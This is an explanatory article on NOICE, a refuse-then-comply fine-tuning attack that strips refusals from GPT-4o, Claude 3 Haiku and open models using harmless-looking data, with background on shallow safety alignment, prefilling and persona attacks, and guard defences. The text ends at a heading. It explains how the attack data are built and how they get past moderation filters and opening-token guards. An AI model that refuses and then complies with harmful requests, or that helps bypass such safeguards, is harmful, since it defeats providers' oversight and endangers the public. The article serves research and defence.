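# "No, of course I can!": how harmless fine-tuning data can undo a language model's refusals

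## Refusal training and why its effect sits in the first few words

Refuse-then-comply training removes a large language model's safety behaviour using training data that contain nothing harmful. In *No, of course I can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary requests, each followed by a refusal on safety grounds and then a normal answer. The trained models responded to harmful requests in the same way, first refusing and then giving the harmful answer.

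They call the method NOICE, for "No, Of Course I Can Execute". It works because of how models learn to refuse, even though its training data are full of refusals.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model uses the request and what it has written so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Each token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so the opening words of a response strongly affect what follows.

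Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe a gap between predicting the next token and being helpful, truthful and harmless. Developers narrow that gap with a further round of training, which produces what researchers call an aligned model.

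*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages of this further round at OpenAI. In the supervised stage, the model learns to imitate example responses, including refusals of harmful requests. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own responses, and a scoring system rewards it for refusing when it should. A refusal is a response, or the opening of one, in which the model declines a request for safety reasons.

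OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that this recipe is brittle, because the model learns when to refuse more than it learns what makes an answer dangerous. Their o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about pyrotechnics but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. With GPT-5, OpenAI began to grade the answer itself, multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score so that a clearly unsafe answer scores zero however useful it is. GPT-5 still refuses plainly malicious requests. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that Kazdan and colleagues attacked, predates this change.

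### Fine-tuning services and their filters

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public. For closed models, some providers sell fine-tuning as a service. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the customer uploads a file of at least ten example requests with the desired answers, OpenAI updates the weights, and the customer receives an identifier for sending requests to the new model. The customer chooses the data but never sees the weights. OpenAI is closing this service and will take no new jobs from January 6, 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page.

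The training rule is short. For a request x and a desired response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the supervised fine-tuning loss is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

θ stands for the model's weights, and p_θ is the probability the model gives to the example's token at position t, given the request and the earlier tokens of the response. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one to which it gives 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all the examples, so the most surprising tokens tend to change the weights most. The loss covers only the response tokens and has no term for safety, so the model keeps its earlier caution only if the weight changes happen not to affect it.

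Providers therefore screen what customers upload. A moderation filter is a classifier that flags harmful text in training data, requests or responses. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes one that checks a customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training starts. If it detects harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. Microsoft also tests the finished model in simulated conversations and blocks its deployment if too many responses are harmful.

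In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested three such moderation filters on 100 harmful requests from their own training data. OpenAI's tool flagged 17, and the other two flagged 4 and 6. They did somewhat better on the matching harmful answers, flagging 17 to 27. GPT-4, instructed to act as a judge, caught all 100, so much of the problem lay in the particular classifiers, which a provider could fix. But a filter of this kind checks only the text it is given, so even a good classifier has nothing to catch when that text is harmless.

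### How researchers count harm

Most of the numbers in this literature come from one test, HEx-PHI. To build it, Qi and colleagues sorted the uses prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies into 11 categories, including malware and fraud, and collected 30 harmful requests for each, or 330 in total. Kazdan and colleagues give its size as 300.

There are thousands of responses, too many to read by hand, so a second language model judges them. In the original version, GPT-4 received the usage policy, the request, the response and a scoring guide, and returned a score from 1 to 5. Qi and colleagues counted only the 5s as harmful. Kazdan and colleagues used GPT-4o, and checked several hundred of its judgments by hand to make sure that people found a similar share of responses harmful.

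The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers in a way the judge rates as harmful. On a set of 330 requests, a rate of 1.5% means about five harmful answers. Judges and thresholds differ between papers, so a gap of a few points between two papers' rates means little, but a jump from 5% to 60% within one paper is hard to attribute to such differences. The rate can also miss harm when the judge is a classifier that fails to recognise it. Kazdan and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation tool recognised only 60% of the HEx-PHI requests as harmful, which is one reason to use a language model as judge instead.

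### Harmless data can weaken safety

Training on harmful answers unsurprisingly makes a model give harmful answers. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on only 100 such examples, and its rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI rose from 1.8% to 91.8%. More troublingly, the rate also rose after fine-tuning on data that nobody had designed to do damage. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for a single pass on Alpaca, a widely used public collection of everyday instructions and answers, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open model from Meta, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another public collection, raised the rate somewhat less in both models.

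Qi and colleagues offered two possible causes. The model might forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training that rewards helpfulness might conflict with training that rewards caution. They also warned that an attacker might look for, or build, entirely harmless datasets that damage safety the most, and that screening the data would then do little to help. Refuse-then-comply training uses such a dataset.

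The problem persists in newer models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples. Updating every weight took it from 6.2% to 75.4%, while training only a small set of added weights left it at 2.4%.

### Shallow safety alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave an influential explanation of why a few harmless examples can undo safety training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argued that this training changes a model's behaviour mainly in the first few tokens of its response. They call this shallow safety alignment.

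Suppose, as an extreme case, that training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the two, which is 0, so the model looks safe in ordinary tests. But if anything puts that first token in place, the model is certain to write the rest.

Real models are less extreme, but their refusals are highly uniform. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. A stock opening alone is weak evidence that refusal depends on those words, since the model could also have a deeper disposition to refuse. So Qi and colleagues tried the phrases on base models, which had no safety training. They prefilled each response, meaning they fixed its first words and let the model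 continue from there. The table gives the share of HEx-PHI requests that then got a harmful answer.

| Prefilled opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting a base model's reply with five words of apology made it almost as safe as an aligned model. Qi and colleagues find this unsurprising, because in ordinary language a refusal is not normally followed by the thing refused, and a base model has already learned that pattern from its training text. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by making a few opening words of refusal more likely and relying on the learned pattern for the rest. The protection then depends on the model not complying after it starts to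 refuse, and refuse-then-comply training weakens it by teaching the model to continue from a refusal into an answer.

The base-model experiment shows that the shortcut exists, but not that aligned models use it. To test that, Qi and colleagues compared aligned models with their base versions token by token, using the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. It is calculated as the average, over tokens drawn from the first model, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. The team attached a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests, fed both models the request and a growing stretch of the answer, and measured the divergence at each position. It was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards,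 so once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model predicted its next words much as the base model did.

The model's behaviour matched the measurement. When the team prefilled the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases, compared with almost none without prefilling. Prefilling ten tokens raised the rate to 51.5%, and forty raised it only to 57.0%, so most of the increase came from the first five tokens.

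The fine-tuning loss makes this shallow effect easy to remove. An aligned model gives the opening tokens of a harmful answer a very low probability, so when it is trained on harmful examples, those tokens have the largest losses and cause the largest changes. In one run on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The fine-tuned model differed most from the original in the first few tokens of its answers.

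The case is weaker for harmless data. Qi and colleagues say only that the early tokens "may also play an important role" there, and their 2025 version adds that shallow alignment does not account for every vulnerability. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists shallow alignment alongside several other explanations, including that safety depends on a sparse set of weights and that fine-tuning data can resemble the data used for safety training. These explanations could well be true together. The token-by-token measurements also come from two model families of about seven billion parameters, small and old by current standards, though the argument about why refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens does not depend on size.

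The argument is that neither stage of safety training teaches the model to refuse once it has begun a harmful response. In the supervised stage, the model imitates responses written by people, who don't naturally write responses that start to give harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. The model therefore never sees how to recover from a harmful opening. In the reinforcement learning stage, the score depends on responses that the model itself has written. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalized for what would come next. A model that can refuse only in its first few words therefore scores as well as one that can also refuse later, so training doesn't push it to learn the latter.

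If that is right, supplying the missing examples should help. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 responses that begin with harmful text and then turn to a refusal, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on these together with ordinary requests. Prefilling five harmful tokens then succeeded in 2.8% of cases instead of 42.1%. The model also lost less of its safety under harmless fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still break its safety. The team separately designed a fine-tuning loss that limits changes to the first few tokens.

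## How refuse-then-comply training changes a model

Kazdan and colleagues assume that the attacker is an ordinary customer of a fine-tuning service who controls only the training examples. They also assume that the provider starts from a model that reliably refuses harmful requests.

Money and the moderation filter limit what the customer can do. In January 2025 OpenAI accepted training files of up to 8 gigabytes but charged $25 per million tokens, so a customer would run out of money long before running out of space. The team therefore capped its attacker at 5,000 examples of no more than 1,000 tokens each. For GPT-4o it set a budget of $100 and spent about $85 on a single pass through 1,000 examples. (These came to 3.3 million tokens, or about 3,300 per example, which is well over the team's own cap.)

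The team also assumed that the provider would reject a job if the filter flagged more than 15% of the examples. That number is a guess, because OpenAI doesn't publish a threshold. OpenAI does warn that too many violations will stop a job and that customers can lose access for repeated suspicious activity.

### The training examples

The team started from HelpSteer, a public dataset of everyday requests and answers. They put the refusal before each answer, followed by a sentence leading into the answer. *Using harmless data to bypass AI alignment*, by Dvijotham, Kazdan and Puri, gives an example in which the model refuses to discuss the origins of ice cream because the information might mislead people, and then discusses them.

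For most models, each example also included a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) that told the model to refuse and then answer. Google's Gemma models do not accept system prompts, so their examples had none.

These data are "harmless" only in a relative sense. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 10.2% of the altered examples, 9.82% of the original HelpSteer data they came from, and 90% of a deliberately harmful dataset. In a set of 5,000, the difference between the first two rates is about 19 examples. A provider could not catch the altered data by lowering its threshold, since a limit strict enough to reject them would reject HelpSteer too.

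For comparison, the team recreated two earlier attacks using the same HelpSteer requests. Affirmative-opening training starts every answer with a cheerful agreement to help. Identity-shifting training uses a system prompt to give the model a totally obedient persona, and the model accepts that role at the start of each answer. The filter flagged 12% of the affirmative-opening examples and 14% of the identity-shifting ones, so both would pass under the assumed limit.

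### Two routes to a harmful answer

A response to a harmful request either opens with a refusal or doesn't. The chance of a harmful answer is therefore the sum of two parts:

P(HR|HP) = P(HR|R,HP) × P(R|HP) + P(HR|not R,HP) × P(not R|HP)

HP is a harmful prompt, HR is a harmful response, and R is an opening refusal. The bar means "given", so P(R|HP) is the probability that the model opens with a refusal when it receives a harmful prompt. P(HR|R,HP) is the probability that it gives a harmful response if it has first refused, and P(HR|not R,HP) is the probability that it gives one if it has not.

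An attacker can raise the total by making refusals rarer or by making the model more likely to comply after it starts to refuse. Kazdan and colleagues measured each quantity for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after one pass through 5,000 examples of each kind. The "formula" column below combines the three columns before it.

| Training | Opens with a refusal | Harmful after a refusal | Harmful without a refusal | Formula | Measured rate |
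|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 3.7% | 87.0% | 11.4% | 8.7% |
| Affirmative-opening | 13.0% | 3.0% | 86.3% | 75.5% | 56% |
| Identity-shifting | 17.3% | 5.0% | 87.3% | 73.1% | 73% |
| Refuse-then-comply | 85.7% | 65.0% | 87.3% | 68.2% | 56% |
| Harmful data | 3.7% | 78.0% | 97.3% | 96.6% | 96% |

Even before fine-tuning, the model gave a harmful answer in 87% of the cases where it did not start with a refusal, as one would expect from shallow safety alignment. It was safe because it nearly always refused. The two earlier attacks cut the refusal rate from 91% to 13% or 17%. They barely changed how likely a harmful answer was with or without an initial refusal, so when the model did refuse, it usually did not go on to comply.

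After refuse-then-comply training, the model still opened with a refusal 86% of the time, but the chance of a harmful answer after a refusal rose from about 4% to 65%. Training on openly harmful data was the only method that raised this chance further, and it also made refusals rare.

Intuitively, the model learns to continue after a refusal instead of ending its response there. It already refuses harmful requests, so for those only the habit of answering afterwards is new. It learns that habit from harmless questions, such as ones about ice cream, and then applies it to harmful requests. The table shows this change in behavior, but not what changed inside the model.

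The formula matches the measured rate for identity-shifting training, where it gives 0.05 × 0.173 + 0.873 × 0.827, or about 73%. It overestimates the rate for refuse-then-comply training, giving 0.65 × 0.857 + 0.873 × 0.143, or about 68%, when the measured rate was 56%. It also overestimates the rate for affirmative-opening training, giving about 75% when the measured rate was again 56%.

The formula is exact only if all its terms describe the same set of responses, and here they don't. The team measured the chance of harm with and without a refusal by prefilling an opening and letting the model continue, but the overall rate comes from responses that the model opened in its own words. A model may well be more likely to give a harmful answer after a fixed phrase than after an opening of its own. For the affirmative-opening row to add up to 56%, the model would have to answer harmfully in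 about 64% of the cases where it didn't refuse, instead of 86%.

The main result holds despite this problem, because the refusal rate and the overall rate of harmful responses set a minimum for the share of refusal-opening responses that were harmful. After refuse-then-comply training, 14.3% of responses did not open with a refusal. Even if all of those were harmful, the other 41.7 points of the 56% overall rate must have come from responses that did open with a refusal, so at least 49% of those were harmful. In the original model, the figure was at most 10%, since only 8.7% of all its responses were harmful.

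### Results on open models

The next table gives attack success rates with no defense. The team trained the open models on about 5,000 examples and GPT-4o on 1,000. Before training, the rate was 9% for Llama, 5% for Gemma and 8.6% for GPT-4o.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary HelpSteer | 47% | 34% | 60% | 4.3% |
| Affirmative-opening | 56% | 37% | 79% | 6.0% |
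| Identity-shifting | 73% | 49% | 69% | 1.3% |
| Refuse-then-comply | 56% | 35% | 66% | 57% |
| Harmful data | 96% | 98% | 98% | Job blocked |

On the open models, refuse-then-comply training reached between 35% and 66%, which is not especially impressive. Identity-shifting training did better on all three. Unaltered HelpSteer data did nearly as much damage as refuse-then-comply data. Adding the refusals raised the figure by nine points on Llama, six on Mistral and one on Gemma, the last of which is within the margin of error. Someone who has a model's weights doesn't need harmless data, because no provider screens what they train on. The open models are useful here mainly because researchers can prefill their responses and see where the harm comes from.

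Larger models were no safer. Among Gemma 2 models, the rate was 32% at 2 billion parameters, 35% at 9 billion and 28% at 27 billion. Among Llama models, it was 24% at 1 billion, 36% at 3 billion, 56% at 8 billion and 53% at 70 billion. Kazdan and colleagues describe this as a general increase with size, but the Llama models come from different releases, so they differ in more than size.

The amount of data mattered more. On Llama-3-8B, the earlier attacks reached their full effect by 1,000 examples, while refuse-then-comply training was still gaining:

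| Examples | Affirmative-opening | Identity-shifting | Refuse-then-comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 8% | 1% |
| 100 | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| 5,000 | 56% | 73% | 56% |

Fine-tuning on ten refuse-then-comply examples lowered Llama's rate of harmful answers below its initial 9%. Gemma's rate fell from 5% to 2% with 100 examples, then rose to 32% with 1,000. Perhaps the models learn to refuse more before they learn to comply after refusing. Llama's results with a prefilled refusal fit this explanation, since its rate was only 3% with 100 examples but 47% with 1,000 and 65% with 5,000. So complying after a refusal, the behavior that defines this attack, takes hundreds of examples to learn, at least for a model of this size.

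### Results on GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku

The method had a much larger effect on the commercial models. After one pass through 1,000 examples, GPT-4o's attack success rate rose from 8.6% to 57%. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model that the team fine-tuned through Amazon's cloud service, went from 1.3% to 72%. OpenAI's filter accepted the refuse-then-comply data and blocked the openly harmful data.

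The two earlier attacks, which had worked well on open models, left GPT-4o below its starting rate of harmful answers. OpenAI's models had previously been easier to attack this way. McLean, Tan and Gleave (2023) reported in *We Found Exploits in GPT-4’s Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* that as few as 100 benign examples could remove GPT-4's core safeguards. Kazdan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI now moderates fine-tuned models more strictly. Too little data is a less likely explanation, since 1,000 examples were enough for both earlier attacks to reach full strength on Llama. If OpenAI's moderation is the cause, the low rates may be due more to blocked answers than to intact refusals, and the fine-tuned models' weights could be as compromised as Llama's.

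The judge applied a fairly loose test, giving a yes or no on whether the response tried to answer in a way that would promote the user's harmful intention. A wrong or useless answer can pass, so the 57% measures willingness to help more than actual danger. The hand checks described earlier make it unlikely that the judge was far off on the overall share, though they compared totals and could miss disagreements over individual responses. The reported error of 2.9 points on GPT-4o's rate is about what one would expect from sampling 300 requests, and it doesn't include how much the rate might vary if someone repeated the training. A rise of nearly 50 points is too large for these limitations to explain.

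It is unclear how much of the rise comes from the training. Dvijotham and colleagues write that they reused the training-time system prompt when they sent harmful requests to GPT-4o. That prompt contains instructions for the same behavior that the model is trained to produce, and they report no separate rate for an untuned model given the same prompt. So the 57% measures the combined effect of the training and the prompt. Some of the effect might come from the prompt alone, and a fine-tuned model might behave much better without it. This does not make the attack less of a threat, since customers write their own system prompts and an attacker can reuse the prompt too.

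Indirect evidence suggests that the system prompt doesn't explain the whole effect. Llama's attack success rate was 1% after training on ten examples. If the team also used the prompt when querying Llama, that run comes close to the missing test of the original model with the prompt. Gemma was trained without a system prompt. Its overall rate of 35% is weak evidence, because ordinary HelpSteer data raised it to 34%. The results after a forced refusal are stronger evidence, because training raised Gemma's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 29%, compared with 14% for the HelpSteer data. The training therefore probably accounts for most of the effect on open models. For GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, the split is unknown, although testing the original models with the prompt would have cost very little.

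### Disclosure and publication

The team told OpenAI about the vulnerability on January 17, 2025, and filed a formal security report six days later. OpenAI acknowledged it on February 21 and paid a bounty, which was $2,000 according to the final paper by Kazdan and colleagues. According to *Using Harmless Data to create Harmful AI*, the team's project page, they told Anthropic on February 5, and Anthropic acknowledged it on February 18. Both companies confirmed that they understood the problem and gave permission to publish. Neither company mentioned a fix in its statement.

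The paper changed considerably between its first version and publication. The first version, from February 2025, reports an attack on only one commercial model, GPT-4o. ServiceNow's *Sanmi Koyejo* page lists the paper at a workshop of that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. By June the team had added the Claude result, the table of conditional probabilities and the comparison with earlier attacks on GPT-4o, though the June text still includes a statement that the team did not run this comparison because of the cost. The version published at ICLR 2026 has two more authors, Abhay Puri and Jason Stanley, and a new subtitle, *Deeper Fine-Tuning Attacks That Bypass Token-Level Safety Mechanisms*, which emphasizes how far into a response an attack reaches.

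The results on GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku don't show how the far more capable models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released would respond. But other models share the weakness. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a closely related method, with no added prompt at query time, to weaken refusals in 16 models, including newer ones from Google and OpenAI. Training responses that opened with a refusal worked better than those with random openings.

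## What the result shows about the depth of refusal training

If safety training works mainly through the first few tokens of a response, a provider should be able to keep a fine-tuned model safe by keeping those tokens safe. Defenses that protect the opening words therefore also test how deep an attack is. An attack is shallow if it changes only how a response begins, and deeper if it also changes how the model continues from a safe beginning.

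### Guards that write the opening

In the Aligned Model Defense, the provider keeps a copy of the original model. For every request, that copy writes the first 15 tokens of the response, usually about a sentence, and the fine-tuned model continues from there. The provider doesn't need to know which requests are harmful, because the original model usually refuses those and begins answering the rest.

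In 2025, Kazdan and colleagues also tested an idealized version, the Forced Refusal Defense, which starts the response to every harmful request with the same short refusal. No provider could run it, since it needs a perfect detector of harmful requests (the team added the refusals by hand). But it makes for a clean experiment, because any harmful answer must come from a model that continued after a refusal.

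The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B after training on 5,000 examples. The original model's rate, with no guard, was 9%.

| Training data | No guard | Aligned Model Defense | Forced refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary HelpSteer | 47% | 14% | 8% |
| Affirmative-opening | 56% | 10% | 3% |
| Identity-shifting | 73% | 14% | 5% |
| Refuse-then-comply | 56% | 48% | 65% |
| Harmful data | 96% | 72% | 78% |

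Both guards nearly stopped the two earlier attacks. The harmful responses that remain under the Aligned Model Defense are about as common as one would expect, given that the original model fails to refuse about 9% of harmful requests and the fine-tuned model then continues from an opening that isn't a refusal. With the probabilities the team measured for Llama, the expected rate of harmful responses after identity-shifting training is 0.05 × 0.907 + 0.873 × 0.093, or about 13%, and the measured rate was 14%. The same calculation for affirmative-opening training gives 11%, against a measured 10%.

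The Aligned Model Defense lowered the success rate of refuse-then-comply training by only eight points. Training on openly harmful data also got past both guards. The guards did little on a larger model too, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, where the rate was 53% with no guard, 51% under the Aligned Model Defense and 57% with a forced refusal.

The difference is less clear on other models. On Mistral-7B, refuse-then-comply training kept 60% and 74% under the two guards, while the earlier attacks kept between 17% and 28%. On Gemma-2-9B, refuse-then-comply training kept 29% under both guards, while the earlier attacks kept 5% to 17%.

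### Why a forced refusal can help the attack

On Llama-3-8B, a guard that forces the model to refuse raised the success rate of refuse-then-comply training from 56% to 65%. According to Kazdan and colleagues, this is because the guard makes the model refuse in a formulaic way, and the training has taught it to answer after that kind of refusal.

The numbers fit this explanation. More refusals alone could not have raised the rate of harmful answers, because the model was even more likely to answer harmfully when it didn't refuse (87%). The increase therefore probably came from the fixed wording. If the 87% also holds for responses that the model opened in its own words, it gave a harmful answer after about 51% of its own refusals, compared with 65% after the fixed phrase. Perhaps its own refusals were longer or more final, and so harder to reverse than a short phrase that breaks off mid-sentence.

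The better-supported finding is that a guaranteed refusal gave little or no protection. I wouldn't conclude much from the increase itself, which is only about twice its sampling error and did not appear on every model. Mistral's rate rose from 66% to 74%, but Gemma-2-9B's fell from 35% to 29%.

### A loss that protects the opening

A provider can also protect the opening during training. Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning loss that resists changes to the first few tokens:

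L(θ) = − Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log rₜ)

Here rₜ is the probability that the model being trained gives to the example's token at position t, divided by the probability the original model gave it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and βₜ sets how strongly the loss limits change from the original model at position t.

The effect is easier to see in the size of the weight updates. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this loss multiplies each token's pull on the weights by

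wₜ = 2 / (1 + rₜ^βₜ)

At the start of training the two models are identical, so rₜ and wₜ are both 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the model comes to favor a token more than the original did, wₜ shrinks. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. Once a token has become ten times as likely as it was, its weight wₜ drops to about 2% of normal where β is 2, but only to 89% where β is 0.1. Training is therefore almost unrestricted after the fifth token, while the opening of the model's response stays close to the original.

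The restrained loss worked well against attacks on the opening of a response. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 88.9% with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the restrained one. For identity-shifting training, the rate fell from 79.5% to 8.1%. Honest customers would lose little performance. The model's score on summarizing conversations fell from 51.7 to 50.1, though its accuracy on school mathematics problems dropped more, from 41.7% to 37.4%.

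Refuse-then-comply training should be harder to stop with a loss that mainly restrains changes to the opening tokens. This attack doesn't need to change the opening, and it trains the new behavior later in the response, where the restraint is weak. A provider could restrain more tokens, but that might also keep the model from learning a customer's legitimate task.

### What a refusal does

Kazdan and colleagues conclude that a refusal protects only while the model treats it as a reason to stop. Earlier attacks make refusals rare, so putting the refusal back restores most of the safety. Refuse-then-comply training, which the team summarizes as "embrace refusal, but change its meaning", keeps the refusal and teaches the model to answer anyway, so the same fix achieves nothing. Harmless data is enough for this because a conversation about ice cream can teach the model to answer after refusing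 as well as a conversation about weapons can.

Base models already tend to stop after a refusal, so safety training may rely on a habit they learned from ordinary text rather than create a new one. That would help explain why fine-tuning can break the habit, since it is a convention of language and further text can teach a different one.

Safety training seems to have strengthened the base models' habit of continuing to refuse after a refusal opening, as well as used it. When Qi and colleagues began responses with refusal openings, the base models still gave some harmful answers, but the safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B gave none. The habit is also not especially fragile, since Llama needed hundreds of refuse-then-comply examples to lose it.

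### Two other readings

The model may have merely learned to obey the system prompt that told it to refuse and then answer, in which case the result would concern instruction-following more than refusals. Gemma again provides the best evidence against this, because the team trained it without a system prompt. Under the Aligned Model Defense, Gemma-2-9B's rate was 29% after refuse-then-comply training and 12% after training on ordinary HelpSteer data, a difference that is not visible without the defense. However, this 17-point effect is much smaller than Llama's, and the question remains open for the commercial models.

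The other possibility is a general drift toward answering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that a shift from refusing to answering, learned only from harmless requests, can carry over to harmful ones. Something like this may account for much of the damage that ordinary HelpSteer data did to Llama. It can't fully explain the effect of refuse-then-comply training, since the model still opened 86% of its responses to harmful requests with a refusal. If general drift were the main cause, the guards should also have contained the damage, as they did with ordinary HelpSteer data, where the rates fell to 14% and 8%.

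A narrower version of the idea is compatible with Kazdan and colleagues' account and may be part of it, since something must explain why a habit the model learned on harmless questions appears on harmful ones. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, studied this kind of carry-over in a setting unrelated to refusals. They trained four small open models on advice that is sound in its context, such as telling researchers to share their data, and then asked them about cases where similar advice would be wrong, such as an app's private user data. The rate of bad advice on privacy rose from 0.2–2.4% to 12–31%.

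The cause seems to be how the models represent the questions internally. Questions from the two settings had similar representations before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning shifted them in similar directions. When Bakman and colleagues added the average shift to the representations of a model that had not been fine-tuned, it gave the bad advice too. When they made the two settings less alike during training, the bad advice mostly became rarer. If refusals work the same way, a model may represent a harmless request followed by a refusal similarly enough to a harmful request followed by a refusal for the new habit to transfer. Nobody has tested this, and in their experiments the behavior carried over mostly between topics that were more closely matched than ice cream and malware.

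### Whether the model still recognizes harm

A model that gives a harmful answer may have failed to detect that the request was harmful, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) divided refusal into three stages: detecting a harmful request, opening with a refusal, and completing that refusal without harmful content. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples at a time, then used simple classifiers called probes to check whether the model's internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

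After identity-shifting training, the probes worked almost as well as on the original model. The model had become compliant without losing the distinction. After training on harmful examples, the distinction remained clear in the middle layers and faded in the later ones. (A model processes each token through a stack of layers, and the last layer's output determines the next token.)

Leong and colleagues' results on completing a refusal make the distinction between Kazdan and colleagues' method and earlier ones less clear than Kazdan and colleagues' results suggest. Even after a refusal opening of 50 tokens, both kinds of fine-tuned model in Leong and colleagues' experiment still gave unsafe answers about half as often as they did without it, and identity-shifting training did more damage on this test than harmful data. In Kazdan and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3-8B, by contrast, a forced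 refusal cut the rate of unsafe answers after identity-shifting training from 73% to 5%. The experiments used different models, judges and training data. Leong and colleagues trained on ten examples devoted to the persona, while Kazdan and colleagues added the persona to 5,000 ordinary requests. Identity-shifting training therefore isn't inherently shallow, although the version that Kazdan and colleagues built was.

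In the more recent *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo and colleagues studied ordinary harmless data. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training and then fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples. At each layer, they converted the model's internal state into scores for possible next words, and compared the highest-scoring refusal word with the highest-scoring compliance word. Before the fine-tuning, the refusal score became the higher of the two in the late layers. Afterwards, the signal to refuse survived, with the refusal score still rising through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher.

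In another experiment, copying the last layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of refusal's lead over compliance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the last layer's state determines the next word almost directly, so copying it would restore the lead wherever the damage had occurred.

The recovery experiments are more persuasive. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. Starting the response with a fixed refusal phrase, with no change to the weights, cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. The model is unlikely to have relearned what counts as harmful from ten examples or a fixed phrase, so it probably still had that knowledge after fine-tuning. On a version of the model with much less extra safety training, the same phrase cut the rate only from 85.7% to 34.9%,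 which again suggests that safety training helps the model stop after a refusal.

These results make it plausible that a model can still recognize harm after refuse-then-comply training, but they don't establish it, because this attack disables the refusal opening that restored safe behavior in Guo and colleagues' models. The trained model's refusals don't show whether it has detected harm, because it has learned to refuse harmless requests too. A probe could settle the question, and the defense *Any-Depth Alignment* already draws on evidence that safety-trained models detect harm late in a response.

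### How far the conclusion reaches

Someone who can train a model can easily change its refusal behavior, including what it does after refusing, with data that a moderation filter has no reason to block. The results with the guards show this for several open models. Refusals seem unusually vulnerable to fine-tuning, although further training can erode any learned skill. Guo and colleagues trained a Llama model to answer science questions, then fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples, and its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4%. Fine-tuning their safety-trained Llama models on the same number of examples raised attack success rates from 0% to between 60% and 86%. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the refusals seem to have eroded more than the science skills.

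The models tested were protected largely by refusing at the start of a response, so the result does not show that all safety training is shallow. A model that has also learned to break off partway through a harmful answer, like the one Qi and colleagues trained on 256 such examples, would have another chance to stop after the initial refusal failed. An attacker might be able to train that away too, but would need examples in which the model begins to break off and then continues, and these could be harder to write about harmless topics such as ice cream.

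## Defences for fine-tuning services

A fine-tuning provider receives the customer's data, trains the model and then runs it, so the provider can intervene at each stage. Researchers have built defences for every stage, but have tested few of them against refuse-then-comply training.

### Screening the data

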